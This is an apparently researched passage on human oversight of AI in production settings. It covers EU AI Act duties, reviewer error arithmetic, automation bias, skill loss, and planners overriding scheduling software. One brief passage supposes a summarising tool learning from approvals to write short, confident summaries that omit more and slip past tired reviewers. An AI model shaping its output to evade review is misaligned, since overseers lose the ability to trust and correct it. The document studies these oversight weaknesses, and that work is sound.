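- (a) Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance. The reactor's operator would need to know which ingredients the model had seen.
- (b) Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what the system produces.
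- (c) Interpret the output correctly. An operator should know whether "95% confidence" refers to the batch's purity or to the temperature forecast.
- (d) Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
- (e) Intervene, or stop the system so that it comes to rest in a safe state. For a hot reactor, the safe state may require the cooling to stay on.

Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act covers systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* explains that two people must generally verify a match before the deployer acts on it. There is no such rule for factories.

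Article 26 sets out the deployer's main duties. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and tell affected workers before using a high-risk system in the workplace.

Sterz and colleagues find most of their own conditions in the Act. Items (d) and (e) concern the power to act, and (a) and (c) concern knowledge. Little in the Act corresponds directly to intentions, since the law regulates what people do more than why they do it. They also criticise the list for mixing a specific device, the stop button, with vague demands for understanding, and for singling out one psychological bias while ignoring problems such as exhaustion. The list doesn't mention the system's inputs. The operator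 whose thermometer read two degrees low could have understood the model's output perfectly and still overheated the batch.

### Which production systems are covered, and when

Systems become high-risk in two main ways. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including employment and critical infrastructure, according to National Law Review. Annex I lists product-safety laws covering goods such as medical devices. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, an AI system that is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if that law requires an outside body to assess the product.

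Many systems that propose production decisions fall outside both annexes. Software that puts the plant's jobs in order is probably not high-risk, but it would be if it assigned shifts to workers according to their individual behaviour or personal traits. A model that chooses a reactor temperature to save time is probably not high-risk either, but one that acts as a safety device on a pressure vessel could be. AI that controls safety equipment in a public water supply would count as critical infrastructure. Neither annex obviously covers the batch summary, so the medicine company's oversight duties there come mainly from drug law. Article 14 doesn't apply directly to AI in cars and aircraft, but their regulators must take its requirements into account, as EASA is now doing.

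The high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026 for Annex III systems. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) notes that the regulation also amends EU rules on machinery and civil aviation. A machine builder should therefore check the revised machinery rules as well as Article 14.

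### Green's objection

Ben Green's 2022 article *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* examines 41 policy documents and argues that such policies ask people to provide oversight they mostly can't. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, quote his conclusion that the policies “legitimize government uses of faulty and controversial algorithms” without fixing the algorithms. An agency can justify adopting an otherwise unacceptable tool by having an employee check it. If the tool harms someone, the agency and the vendor can blame the employee. A rule meant to protect the public may therefore lead to more faulty systems and more moral crumple zones.

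Factories could run the same risk under Europe's draft Annex 22, which accepts less testing of a model if an operator makes the final decision. If the operator catches few errors, the firm has replaced a real test with a weak one. The draft also requires the operator to be monitored, but this helps only if inspectors enforce it.

One reply is that the law can require proof that the oversight works. Green largely agrees and proposes institutional oversight, in which an agency must first justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that people can oversee it as planned. Sterz and colleagues warn against dismissing human oversight before anyone has settled what would make it effective. They read Article 14(1) as already requiring, at a minimum, that the measures be capable of reducing the risk. On that reading, a stop button and a training certificate wouldn't be enough if the overseers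 couldn't use them to prevent harm. But the Act doesn't specify a test, so standards bodies and courts will have to decide what counts as proof.

Factories can prove that reviewers catch errors more easily than many government offices can, because a company can plant known errors in the files its reviewers check. The test requires many planted errors, however. A reviewer would have to catch 29 out of 29 before the plant could be 95% confident that she misses fewer than one in ten, and 299 out of 299 for fewer than one in a hundred. A requirement to prove that review works also needs a consequence for failure. If the reviewers fail and the regulator lets the plant carry on after adding a second signature, Green's objection still applies.

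### Air traffic control and the 2026 framework

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) try to make oversight specific enough to check. They divide it into three layers: real-time oversight, where people correct or stop individual outputs; systemic oversight, where people look for patterns across many outputs and change the system or how it is used; and compliance oversight, where people enforce regulations and contracts. People in every layer monitor, assess risks, decide and intervene. A template asks an organisation to write down who does this, what information they use, how often they look and what they have authority to change.

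One worked example is air traffic control, where AI can forecast traffic 20 to 30 minutes ahead, predict collisions and recommend new flight paths. A recommendation may resolve one conflict and create another, and the aircraft keep moving while the controller decides. The controller therefore compares the AI's predictions with other information, such as radar and the flight strips that record each aircraft's details. She can accept a recommendation, change it, reject it, check with a pilot or, if the risk is high, temporarily switch the function off. Her supervisor watches the workload across the airspace and can split a busy sector between controllers.

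Engineers and experienced controllers look for systemic problems by investigating serious incidents and reviewing trends weekly or monthly. The logs would include intermediate steps, such as the wind estimate behind a predicted path, so that these reviewers can find out why a prediction was wrong. Compliance staff examine audits and incident reports, and can demand corrections or suspend a system. Many organisations have a basic backup with just enough functions to land every aircraft safely if the main system becomes unusable.

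Writing an oversight plan with a template can expose gaps. In an air traffic example, Gaube and colleagues identify heavy workload and unclear responsibilities between controllers and supervisors as risks. In a hiring example, they found that responsibility could become diffuse between two official overseers. They tried the template in four fields and report that it was useful, but did not measure whether it reduced accidents or errors. They define oversight as effective only if it makes harm less likely or less severe, so a plan made with the template still needs to be tested.

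Someone applying the template to the reactor that harmed eleven patients would ask what information could reveal the by-product. The operator has no such information, so real-time oversight can't address the risk, however attentive she is. As a form of systemic oversight, the plant could have a chemist test the first batches from each new supplier for unfamiliar substances, with authority to return the reactor to 60 degrees until the results arrive.

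## Whether human reviewers catch the AI's errors

A chemist can find a by-product because she has a test for it. Most reviewers have only the AI's proposal, some records and a few minutes, and they sometimes change a correct proposal. Review therefore introduces errors as well as removing them, and plant managers need to know whether it introduces more than it removes.

### Errors repaired and errors added

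Let p be the share of the AI's proposals that are wrong, d the chance that a reviewer repairs a wrong proposal, and f the chance that she spoils a correct one. For each proposal she reviews, she removes p × d errors on average and adds (1 − p) × f. If both kinds of mistake cost the same, review helps only when

p × d > (1 − p) × f, which is the same as d/f > (1 − p)/p.

d/f must exceed 19 (0.95/0.05) when the AI is wrong 5% of the time, and 199 when it is wrong 0.5% of the time.

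Suppose a reviewer repairs 80% of wrong proposals and spoils 2% of correct ones, a ratio of 40. If the AI makes 50 errors in 1,000 proposals, she repairs 40 of them and spoils 19 correct proposals, which leaves 29 errors. If the supplier then improves the AI so that it makes only five errors in 1,000, she repairs four and spoils about 20 at the same rates. That leaves 21 errors, compared with five if the plant had used the AI's proposals without her review.

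Letting a wrong proposal through rarely costs the same as spoiling a correct one. If it costs 50 times as much, the required ratio is 50 times lower. At an error rate of 0.5%, the ratio falls from 199 to about 4, and the same reviewer is well worth having. If a wrong proposal costs 1,000 times as much, the ratio falls to 0.2, and even someone who rejected proposals at random would save money. But the plant would then save more by rejecting every proposal, which means the AI isn't good enough to use.

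Review also takes time. A reviewer who approves 400 proposals in an eight-hour shift has 72 seconds for each, if she takes no breaks. At 250 words a minute, reading a 300-word proposal would take all 72 seconds and leave no time to check it. If her time costs $40 an hour, each review costs 80 cents. If the AI is wrong 0.5% of the time and she catches 80% of its errors, the plant pays for an average of 250 reviews, or $200, for each error corrected.

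### Automation bias

In these examples d stays the same whatever the AI does. In practice, people notice less when a machine is also monitoring. The psychologist Linda Skitka and two colleagues showed this in a 1999 paper, *Does Automation Bias Decision-making?* According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), they had two groups of student volunteers, 80 people in all, fly a basic simulator, one group with an automated aid and one without.

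Skitka describes the task in *Automation*, a report to NASA on what appears to be the same experiment. The students followed a moving target with a joystick and pressed buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a point on a map. There were 100 such events over eight short flights. The aid announced most of them and recommended a response, but it missed six and gave wrong advice on another six. Skitka had told the students that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

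Students with the aid overlooked 2.44 of the six unannounced events on average, compared with 0.18 for students without it. They also followed 3.92 of the six wrong recommendations, although the correct information was on the same screen. They made these errors despite underestimating the aid's accuracy. On average they guessed that it gave the right advice about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%.

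The aid still raised the students' overall score from about 84 correct responses in 100 to 89, which matters to a company deciding whether to buy it. A company that already has the aid and wants to know what the human adds would compare the 89 with the aid's score on its own, which was 88. By that measure, the students' monitoring added only about one correct response in 100.

These were students doing an unfamiliar task in the 1990s, so the exact rates are outdated. But professionals have shown similar weaknesses. Mosier, Skitka and Heers gave airline pilots simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Making the pilots accountable for their performance did not significantly affect it. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but the researchers found this only in a later analysis, and careful pilots may be more likely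 to feel accountable. The study is weak evidence that requiring a signature by itself makes people check.

### Errors that hardly ever occur

A reviewer who distrusts the AI completely can still miss its errors if they are rare. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people searched cluttered images for objects such as tools, and were much worse at finding them when few images contained one.

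The effect also appears among experts at work. Over nine months, Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a hospital's screening service. Six radiologists later read the same 100 mammograms in a session where half the cases showed cancer. According to *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases*, radiologists missed 30% of these cancers in the clinic and 12% in the session. Some of the difference might be because the session was a test rather than a busy clinic.

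People are most likely to miss the rarest items. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports on a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

A more accurate AI is therefore harder to review. When its error rate falls from 5% to 0.5%, the required ratio of d to f rises about tenfold, and d probably falls because the reviewer so rarely finds an error.

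Some of these misses are easy to prevent. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that people searching for rare targets often responded too quickly and could catch their own mistakes if allowed to correct the last response. A plant could hold each approved bottle for a few seconds so the inspector can call it back. This works for an inspector who sees the crack just after pressing the button, but it doesn't help a reviewer whose summary omits a deviation. Findings about visual search apply well to inspecting bottles or camera images, and much less well to reviewing documents and schedules.

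### The Siemens inspectors

The best experiment on factory review took place at a Siemens plant in Zug, Switzerland, in 2021. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, asked 48 experienced workers to inspect images of 200 circuit boards, 28 of them defective. They had 35 minutes, or about ten seconds a board. Every worker saw a picture of a faultless board and an AI score from 0 (almost certainly defective) to 100. Workers were randomly assigned either to a control group, which saw only these, or to a group that also saw a heatmap marking where the AI suspected a defect.

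The published accuracy figures imply that the AI alone made five errors, passing two defective boards and flagging three good ones. At this 2.5% error rate, a reviewer's ratio of d to f has to exceed 39. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the published rates and rounded.

| | AI alone | Workers with score | Workers with score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong AI predictions overruled (d) | – | 86.4% | 96.9% |
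| Correct AI predictions overruled (f) | – | 6.5% | 1.4% |
| d/f | – | 13 | 69 |
| Defective boards passed, of 28 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Good boards rejected, of 172 | 3 | 8 | 1 |

Workers who saw only the score corrected most of the AI's errors but overruled so many of its correct predictions that they ended up with about 13 mistakes instead of five. Workers with the heatmap made about three mistakes, and both groups took around five seconds a board.

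The heatmap workers still passed as many defective boards as the AI did on its own. They found nearly all the defects it had missed, but approved about as many defective boards that it had correctly flagged. If Siemens cared only about defects reaching customers, their review would not have helped. It might work better to let workers reject any board but require a second inspection before anyone approves a board the AI flagged. That would keep the AI's correct warnings and add the workers' own discoveries, but it would mean more inspections.

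All the workers judged the same five AI errors, so the experiment is better evidence about differences between workers than about differences between errors. Defects were also more common than in the workers' usual work, which may have kept them alert.

The same team repeated the experiment in 2024 with 113 American radiologists looking for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. This time the heatmap did not help them catch the AI's errors. They overruled 50.8% of its wrong predictions with the heatmap and 57.7% without it. They also overruled fewer correct predictions with the heatmap, so it seems to have made them agree with the AI more often. A worker can quickly check a highlighted spot on a circuit board against the reference picture, which every board should match, but a radiologist has no picture of what the patient's lung would look like if it were healthy.

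On the X-rays, the AI missed two of the seven lesions and raised three false alarms. Radiologists with heatmaps missed fewer than one lesion on average but raised about ten false alarms, so they made more mistakes in total. Their review is still worthwhile if missing a lesion is at least five times as bad as a false alarm, and most patients would probably say it is.

### Combinations of people and AI

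In experiments, human reviewers often lower the AI's accuracy. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It compared results across tasks using Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations.

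On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The combination outperformed both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

One study in the analysis, by a different team, shows the pattern. It used the same interface for three tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time. People identified 55% of fake hotel reviews correctly alone and 69% with the AI, still below the AI's 73%. They classified 81% of bird pictures correctly alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves over the AI.

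Explanations made no significant difference on average, which seems to contradict the Siemens result, but the average covers many kinds of explanation and task, and the experiments varied greatly. An explanation probably helps if the reviewer can check it faster than she could do the task herself, as the Siemens workers could.

The AI systems in these experiments are out of date, so their error rates are weak evidence about current systems. But that makes the pattern more worrying than reassuring, because people made the results worse when they reviewed AI that outperformed them, and more reviews will be like this as AI outperforms people at more decisions.

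This doesn't mean plants should dismiss their reviewers. The analysis left out tasks that people or AI can't do alone, and in more than 95% of the systems a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. A quality reviewer can also call the shop floor or ask for another lab test, whereas people in such experiments mostly judge what is on the screen. Only three of the experiments gave people and AI separate parts of a task in advance. Those combinations did slightly better than people or AI alone, but with so few experiments the gain could easily be chance.

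### Approval fatigue

Most experiments last an hour or two, but a reviewer may approve proposals all day, day after day. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes approval fatigue in people who supervise AI agents, systems that carry out many steps by themselves and stop to ask permission for some of them. After enough of these requests, users stop paying close attention to what they approve. Even experienced programmers start to treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and to assume that code is correct if it passes its tests.

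Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on users' own accounts and give no figure for how often people approve an agent's action without reading it. A high approval rate wouldn't show whether people had read what they approved, just as it didn't for the planner who accepts every draft schedule. The time taken is better evidence, because someone who approves a 300-word plan three seconds after it appears hasn't read it.

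A completely exhausted reviewer approves everything, so both d and f are zero. She doesn't make the AI's output worse, and if the AI was already good, the plant may not notice any change. The danger is that the plant relied on her to catch errors when it decided to test the model less thoroughly, as draft Annex 22 would allow, or to set wider operating limits.

### Skill loss

Rest may cure fatigue, but it doesn't restore lost skill. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation. The more a system does by itself, the less its operators practise, so they are least prepared when it fails and they have to step in. The failures they have to handle also tend to be difficult.

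The most discussed recent evidence comes from medicine. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centres that introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The study covered only colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of 648 examinations in the three months afterwards.

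The Polish study compared the months before the AI arrived with the months after, without randomisation. Zhou points out that the patients in the two periods differed, that the study may not have adjusted for every difference, and that it didn't report how long the doctors spent looking. Venet Osmani, an AI researcher quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), notes that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI arrived, so the doctors may just have been busier. A 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found no other study with direct evidence of skill loss.

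A Norwegian trial has since found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before AI, with AI and after its removal. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. AI helped the seven less experienced doctors while they had it, raising their rate from 31.9% to 39.5%. Their rate after its removal was 36.3%, but once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, this was about the same as before AI, with no clear gain or loss.

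The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The Norwegian trial's estimate is uncertain enough that experienced doctors' detection rate could have fallen to roughly 23%, nearly as large a drop as in Poland. The Polish doctors were also still using AI on some days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once doctors stop using AI.

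A plant whose inspection camera breaks down for one night is in a similar situation to the Polish one, because its inspectors were relying on the camera the day before. The plant should not assume that they will catch as many cracked bottles as they did before it bought the camera. But the size of the drop in Poland can't be used to predict the drop in a factory, where the defects, training and number of items per hour are different.

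### Countermeasures

A plant that responds to a bad batch by adding another signature and an on-screen reminder should not expect much improvement. In a second experiment, Skitka had 144 students work alone or in pairs with the same kind of unreliable aid. Adding a second person made no significant difference to how many events they missed or how much wrong advice they followed. Neither did displaying the word "Verify" with every recommendation, or telling students in training that they must verify the aid's advice. Students who were taught about the two kinds of error and how to avoid them followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong recommendations, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events.

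**Deciding before seeing the proposal.** A reviewer who records her own judgment first can't be swayed by the AI's. Suppose the AI wrongly judges 5% of batches, the reviewer wrongly judges 10%, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree about 14% of batches, which she can examine again, and both will be wrong about only 0.5%. In practice, both will be wrong more often than this, because a case that is hard for one is often hard for the other. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this method to stop people anchoring on the AI's answer, but note that users may dislike systems that reduce their reliance on the AI. The reviewer also has to do the whole job herself, which removes most of the time the AI saves. Plants could use the method only for expensive decisions and a random sample of the rest.

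Planting hidden test errors in the AI's proposals can measure how many errors reviewers catch. It may also help them catch more, because it makes errors less rare. In laboratory search tasks, planting known targets and telling people afterwards whether they found them has reduced misses, but mainly for the kind of target planted. A reviewer who practises on altered dates may get no better at noticing that a deviation has been left out.

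Planted errors can also make the reviewer too suspicious. Suppose two of her 400 daily proposals are wrong, and planted errors raise the share she catches from 70% to 88%, the same rise as in the mammogram study, where the share of cancers was raised to half. She then catches an extra 0.36 errors a day. But if f, the share of correct proposals she spoils, rises by just a tenth of a percentage point, she also spoils an extra 0.4 a day. If a missed error and a spoiled proposal cost the same, the plant is slightly worse off. It should therefore also insert difficult but correct proposals and count how many she changes.

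**Rotation and breaks.** Mitchell and colleagues suggest enforced breaks, shorter shifts and moving people between AI-assisted and unassisted work. Breaks are easy to arrange and very likely help tired reviewers, but Mitchell and colleagues don't measure how many more errors a rested reviewer of AI output catches. The case for alternating assisted and unassisted work is weaker, because the Polish centres did roughly this, assigning examinations to AI or no AI by date, and unassisted detection still fell. If AI caused the fall, occasional unassisted days were not enough practice to prevent it. The Norwegian results suggest that longer periods without AI might be enough, but nobody has compared the two schedules directly.

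**Reviewing fewer, better-chosen proposals** has the most direct support from the error arithmetic. Suppose the AI makes four errors in 400 proposals, and three of them are among the 40 proposals with its lowest confidence scores. The error rate in that group is 7.5%, so a reviewer needs a ratio of d to f of only about 12, compared with 359 for the other 360 proposals. If she reviews only the 40, she has 12 minutes for each instead of 72 seconds. She won't see the fourth error, so the plant still needs random checks to find out whether the confidence scores are reliable.

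When an AI agent produces one long piece of work, such as a validation plan, the plant has to choose when to review it. Luo and Ding (2026) model this choice mathematically in *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*. The agent works through a fixed number of steps without fully knowing what the human wants, and its expected error grows with each step since the last review. Each review also takes more work than the one before, because there is more to read. Under these assumptions, the gaps between reviews in the best schedule start short and then stay the same or grow. With 12 steps and three reviews, someone might look at the work after steps 2, 5 and 9.

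Luo and Ding report that experiments with agents writing literature reviews and building websites support the principle. It also makes intuitive sense, since an early correction can save the agent from building on a misunderstanding. But the model assumes that every review reduces the error of the work reviewed, so a plant can use it to decide where to put good reviewers but not to judge whether its reviewers are good. The model also doesn't apply to 400 unrelated approvals, where a mistake in the first has no effect on the second.

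### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", a stronger claim than any of these experiments tests. They say that supervising AI gives people fewer chances to gather evidence, question conclusions and practise the underlying task, which makes them worse at those things and therefore worse at supervising. The claim covers three different problems: attention that fades during a shift, skills that weaken over months, and beginners who never acquire the skills.

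There is good evidence that people miss more when they have automated help. Experiments have shown this since the 1990s, and similar lapses occur in people who supervise partly automated cars. The evidence for lasting loss of skill is much weaker. It rests heavily on one Polish study whose result has another possible explanation, and the Norwegian trial found no loss. Mitchell and colleagues also cite brain recordings of people who wrote essays with AI, but weaker brain connectivity while writing an essay doesn't show that someone has become worse at spotting a bad batch record. The less experienced doctors in the Norwegian trial had already performed at least 100 colonoscopies, so the trial doesn't show what happens to someone who learns with AI from the first day.

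Mitchell and colleagues reject the idea that people will adapt to agents as they learned to judge search results. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan already under way, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust to them. The argument about speed is persuasive for programmers whose tools change every few months, but less so for a medicine plant that keeps one frozen model for two years, because reviewers there have time to learn how the model tends to behave.

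Review can also become less reliable without the reviewer losing any skill, because developers often train AI systems on people's approvals. If the summarising tool is trained on the reviewer's approvals, and she accepts short, confident summaries late in the day without checking them, it will learn to write more like them. These are easier to approve and may leave out more. Mitchell and colleagues describe this as a possible feedback loop and don't claim to have observed it in a working system. A plant can guard against it by training the tool only on summaries that someone has independently compared with the full batch record.

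## AI-proposed schedules and the planners who override them

Siemens could count its inspectors' mistakes because someone knew which circuit boards were defective, but a planner's mistakes are harder to count. Nobody knows how good a schedule was until the week is over, and by then the plant has tried only one of the many it could have run. When a planner overrides the software by rejecting or changing its draft schedule, the plant usually doesn't find out how the draft would have performed.

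### How the software builds a schedule

Scheduling software needs a list of jobs, how long each takes, which machines can do it and when it is due. It also needs the changeover times between jobs, which can depend on their order. A filling line, for example, takes longer to clean after a strongly flavoured medicine than after a bland one. Someone then chooses an objective, the quantity the software tries to minimise, such as total lateness or idle time. Fixed rules, such as a limit on how long half-made liquid may stand in a tank, exclude some schedules altogether.

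Three jobs can run in six orders, ten jobs in about 3.6 million, and 20 jobs in more than two billion billion. Scheduling software usually can't try them all, so it may start from a reasonable schedule, swap jobs, keep the swaps that help and stop when its time runs out. AI can help by predicting how long jobs will take or when a machine will fail, or by learning from simulated weeks which job to start next.

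The software can search far more schedules than a planner could by hand, but it uses only what the plant has recorded. There may be no record that a lorry driver has phoned to say he is late, or that the only technician who can set up the labelling machine has a hospital appointment on Tuesday.

### Three jobs on one filling line

Suppose the imagined medicine plant must bottle three syrups on one line, which starts at 6 a.m. Plain syrup takes six hours, cherry five and mint four. They are due 8, 14 and 18 hours after the start, respectively. Switching syrups takes one hour, or three if the line has just run mint, because the smell lingers. The goal is to minimise total hours of lateness.

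The software recommends making the plain syrup first, then cherry, then mint. Plain finishes at hour 6, cherry at hour 12 and mint at hour 17, all on time. Then the planner learns by phone that the caps for the plain syrup, which the stock system lists as delivered, won't arrive until noon, which is hour 6.

| Order | Hours late on the software's data | Hours late if the caps arrive at noon |
|---|---|---|
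| Plain, cherry, mint | 0 | 13 |
| Cherry, plain, mint | 4 | 4 |
| Plain, mint, cherry | 5 | 15 |
| Mint, plain, cherry | 10 | 10 |
| Cherry, mint, plain | 11 | 11 |
| Mint, cherry, plain | 11 | 11 |

If she follows the recommendation, the line stands idle for six hours, plain and cherry are each four hours late, and mint is five hours late. If she swaps the first two jobs, the line fills cherry while it waits for the caps, and only plain is late.

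The plant may still log her swap as a mistake, because it adds four hours of lateness according to the software's data. If the software has found the best order on its own data, no override can score better by that measure, however good the planner's reason.

She could instead enter the caps' arrival time and let the software search again. With three jobs it would find the same sequence she did, but with 20 it would probably find a better one than she could. The next planner would also see the reason for the change. A scheduler with a language model could turn her typed message into an arrival time, but she should check that it recorded noon today and not noon tomorrow. If the language model writes the sequence itself, ordinary software can check it in a fraction of a second, because adding up the hours for one sequence is far easier than finding the best one.

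### Do overrides help?

The most informative field experiments on overrides come from retailers, which can treat thousands of products differently at the same time. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) describes one at a car parts retailer whose merchants could override a data-driven tool. Their overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. The overrides increased profitability for products in the growth stage of their life cycle but reduced it for mature and declining products.

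A later experiment at a spare-parts chain found the opposite on average. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) compared full automation with letting merchants adjust the demand forecasts that went into an inventory algorithm. The adjustments raised profitability by 4.92%. The results may differ because these merchants corrected an input and left the rest of the calculation to the algorithm, like the planner who enters the caps' arrival time, but the experiments may also have differed in other ways.

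In both experiments, people's adjustments helped most with growing products, which tend to have a short sales history. In the later experiment, which covered 17,476 products and 24 merchants, the adjustments cut the average squared forecast error for growing products from 5.98 to 2.35 on the researchers' scale. The error for established products barely changed.

Kesavan and colleagues also ranked the products by the previous year's gross margin. Merchants' adjustments raised profits in the top three tenths, lowered them in three of the bottom four tenths, and had no clear effect in the rest. Yet merchants changed the forecasts for about four in five established products, whether the margin was high or low. The researchers extrapolated that limiting adjustments to the top three tenths would have made the total gain about 7% larger. This fits the case for having people review fewer, better-chosen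 proposals.

Someone with good private information can still make a forecast worse. Let ε be the algorithm's error and η the merchant's adjustment. The variance of the new error is

Var(ε) + Var(η) + 2 Cov(ε, η).

Var(η) is never negative, so adjusting always adds some noise. If a merchant moved forecasts up or down by ten units at random, she would add 100 to the variance and remove nothing. Adjustments reduce the variance only if Cov(ε, η) is below −½ Var(η), so they must oppose the algorithm's errors strongly enough to make up for the noise they add. In the spare-parts experiment, the merchants' adjustments added 2,361 to the variance and removed 4,130, for a net reduction of 1,769.

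In *Forecast value added in demand planning*, Goodwin and De Baets analysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that forecasters' adjustments typically improved accuracy and bias for only just over half of the products. Upward adjustments were more likely to make forecasts worse, while downward ones typically helped, especially when large. Perhaps people raise forecasts because they hope for more sales, but cut them sharply only when they know of a lost order.

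All of this evidence concerns stock and demand, so the percentages don't apply to the order of jobs in a factory. A planner who has just spoken to the lorry driver probably has better grounds for an override than a merchant with a feeling about next month's sales. But she may also move a job because its customer complains the most.

### Why people override

At Alibaba's warehouses, an algorithm tells workers which items to pack in which box, and in what order. In *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that workers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages, which increased packing time. They distinguish two causes. In an information deviation, the worker knows something the algorithm doesn't and has a better solution. In a complexity deviation, the worker can't or won't carry out the instructions exactly, perhaps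 because the items fit only in one awkward arrangement.

Sun and colleagues then trained a model to predict which packages workers would move to a larger box, and adjusted the algorithm's instructions for those packages in advance. Alibaba randomly assigned orders to the old or new algorithm. Among the targeted packages, the new algorithm reduced the share moved to a larger box from 29.5% to 23.8% and cut average packing time by 4.5%.

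The same approach could work in a factory. If a changeover always takes crews 90 minutes but the software allows only 60, a planner who leaves extra time between jobs is correcting the plan. The plant could make her correction unnecessary by updating the changeover time in the software.

People may also reject an algorithm because they have seen it make mistakes, even if they make larger ones themselves. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) tested whether people would accept an imperfect algorithm if they could change its answers. In one laboratory experiment, 288 people earned money by forecasting how school students had ranked in a maths test. Most had to choose between their own forecasts and those of a statistical model, after being told that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. If they had to use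 the model's forecasts unchanged, only 32% chose it. If they could adjust each one by up to ten percentiles, 76% chose it, and they moved its forecasts by less than five on average. People who could adjust the model also made more accurate forecasts than those who couldn't.

In another of their experiments, people's willingness to use the model did not depend on how much they could change it. A company could use this to win acceptance for good software. It could also give planners a control that moves jobs by five minutes and tell them they are in charge, which would make them more comfortable without giving them real power over the schedule. The participants were 22 years old on average and had no experience with the task, so planners with 20 years on the job may be harder to satisfy.

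Aversion to algorithms isn't universal. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) argue in *Algorithm appreciation* that people often prefer algorithmic judgment to human judgment, which fits the evidence on automation bias.

One Amazon tool rechecks warehouse staffing about every three minutes and flags workers to move to busier places, according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* (2026), a newsletter's summary of documents seen by Business Insider. The documents projected savings of nearly seven million labour hours a year. Amazon called the figures inaccurate and said managers stay in charge. A month later, Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers keep overriding its automated staffing software* (2026) reported that managers had repeatedly overridden, disabled or avoided such systems. They complained that the software missed what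 was happening on the floor and overreacted to brief slowdowns. Amazon concluded that recommendations alone wouldn't change the managers' behaviour and planned limits that the system would enforce.

These summaries of leaked documents don't show who was right. The managers may have known their floors well enough to staff them better than the software did, or they may have kept extra workers to protect their own department's figures. BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* adds that the constant overrides seemed to make the system harder to improve. If a manager refuses to reduce a crew, nobody finds out whether the smaller crew would have coped.

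### Why a supervisor may never learn who is better

*Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (De Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) models this problem mathematically. A machine repeatedly advises a person on whether to act, for example whether to take a biopsy, and she makes the decision using both its advice and her own judgment. She doesn't know whether the machine is better or worse than she is, so she revises her belief as results come in. But she sees a result only when she acts. If she decides against a biopsy, she doesn't find out whether there was a tumour, so she learns nothing about the machine from that case.

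Suppose software at the plant recommends which batches need an expensive laboratory test. Of 1,000 batches, 100 have a fault that only this test can find. A good version of the software would flag 90% of the faulty batches and 10% of the sound ones. A bad version would flag 60% of the faulty batches and 30% of the sound ones. The supervisor has the good version but doesn't know which one she has, and she tests the batches it flags. It flags 90 faulty batches and 90 sound ones.

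Each fault she finds multiplies the odds that she has the good version by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. Each false alarm multiplies them by 0.1/0.3, or one third. One of each therefore halves the odds, and after 90 of each she would be practically certain that she has the bad version. She has not counted the 810 sound batches that the software correctly left alone, because she never tested them.

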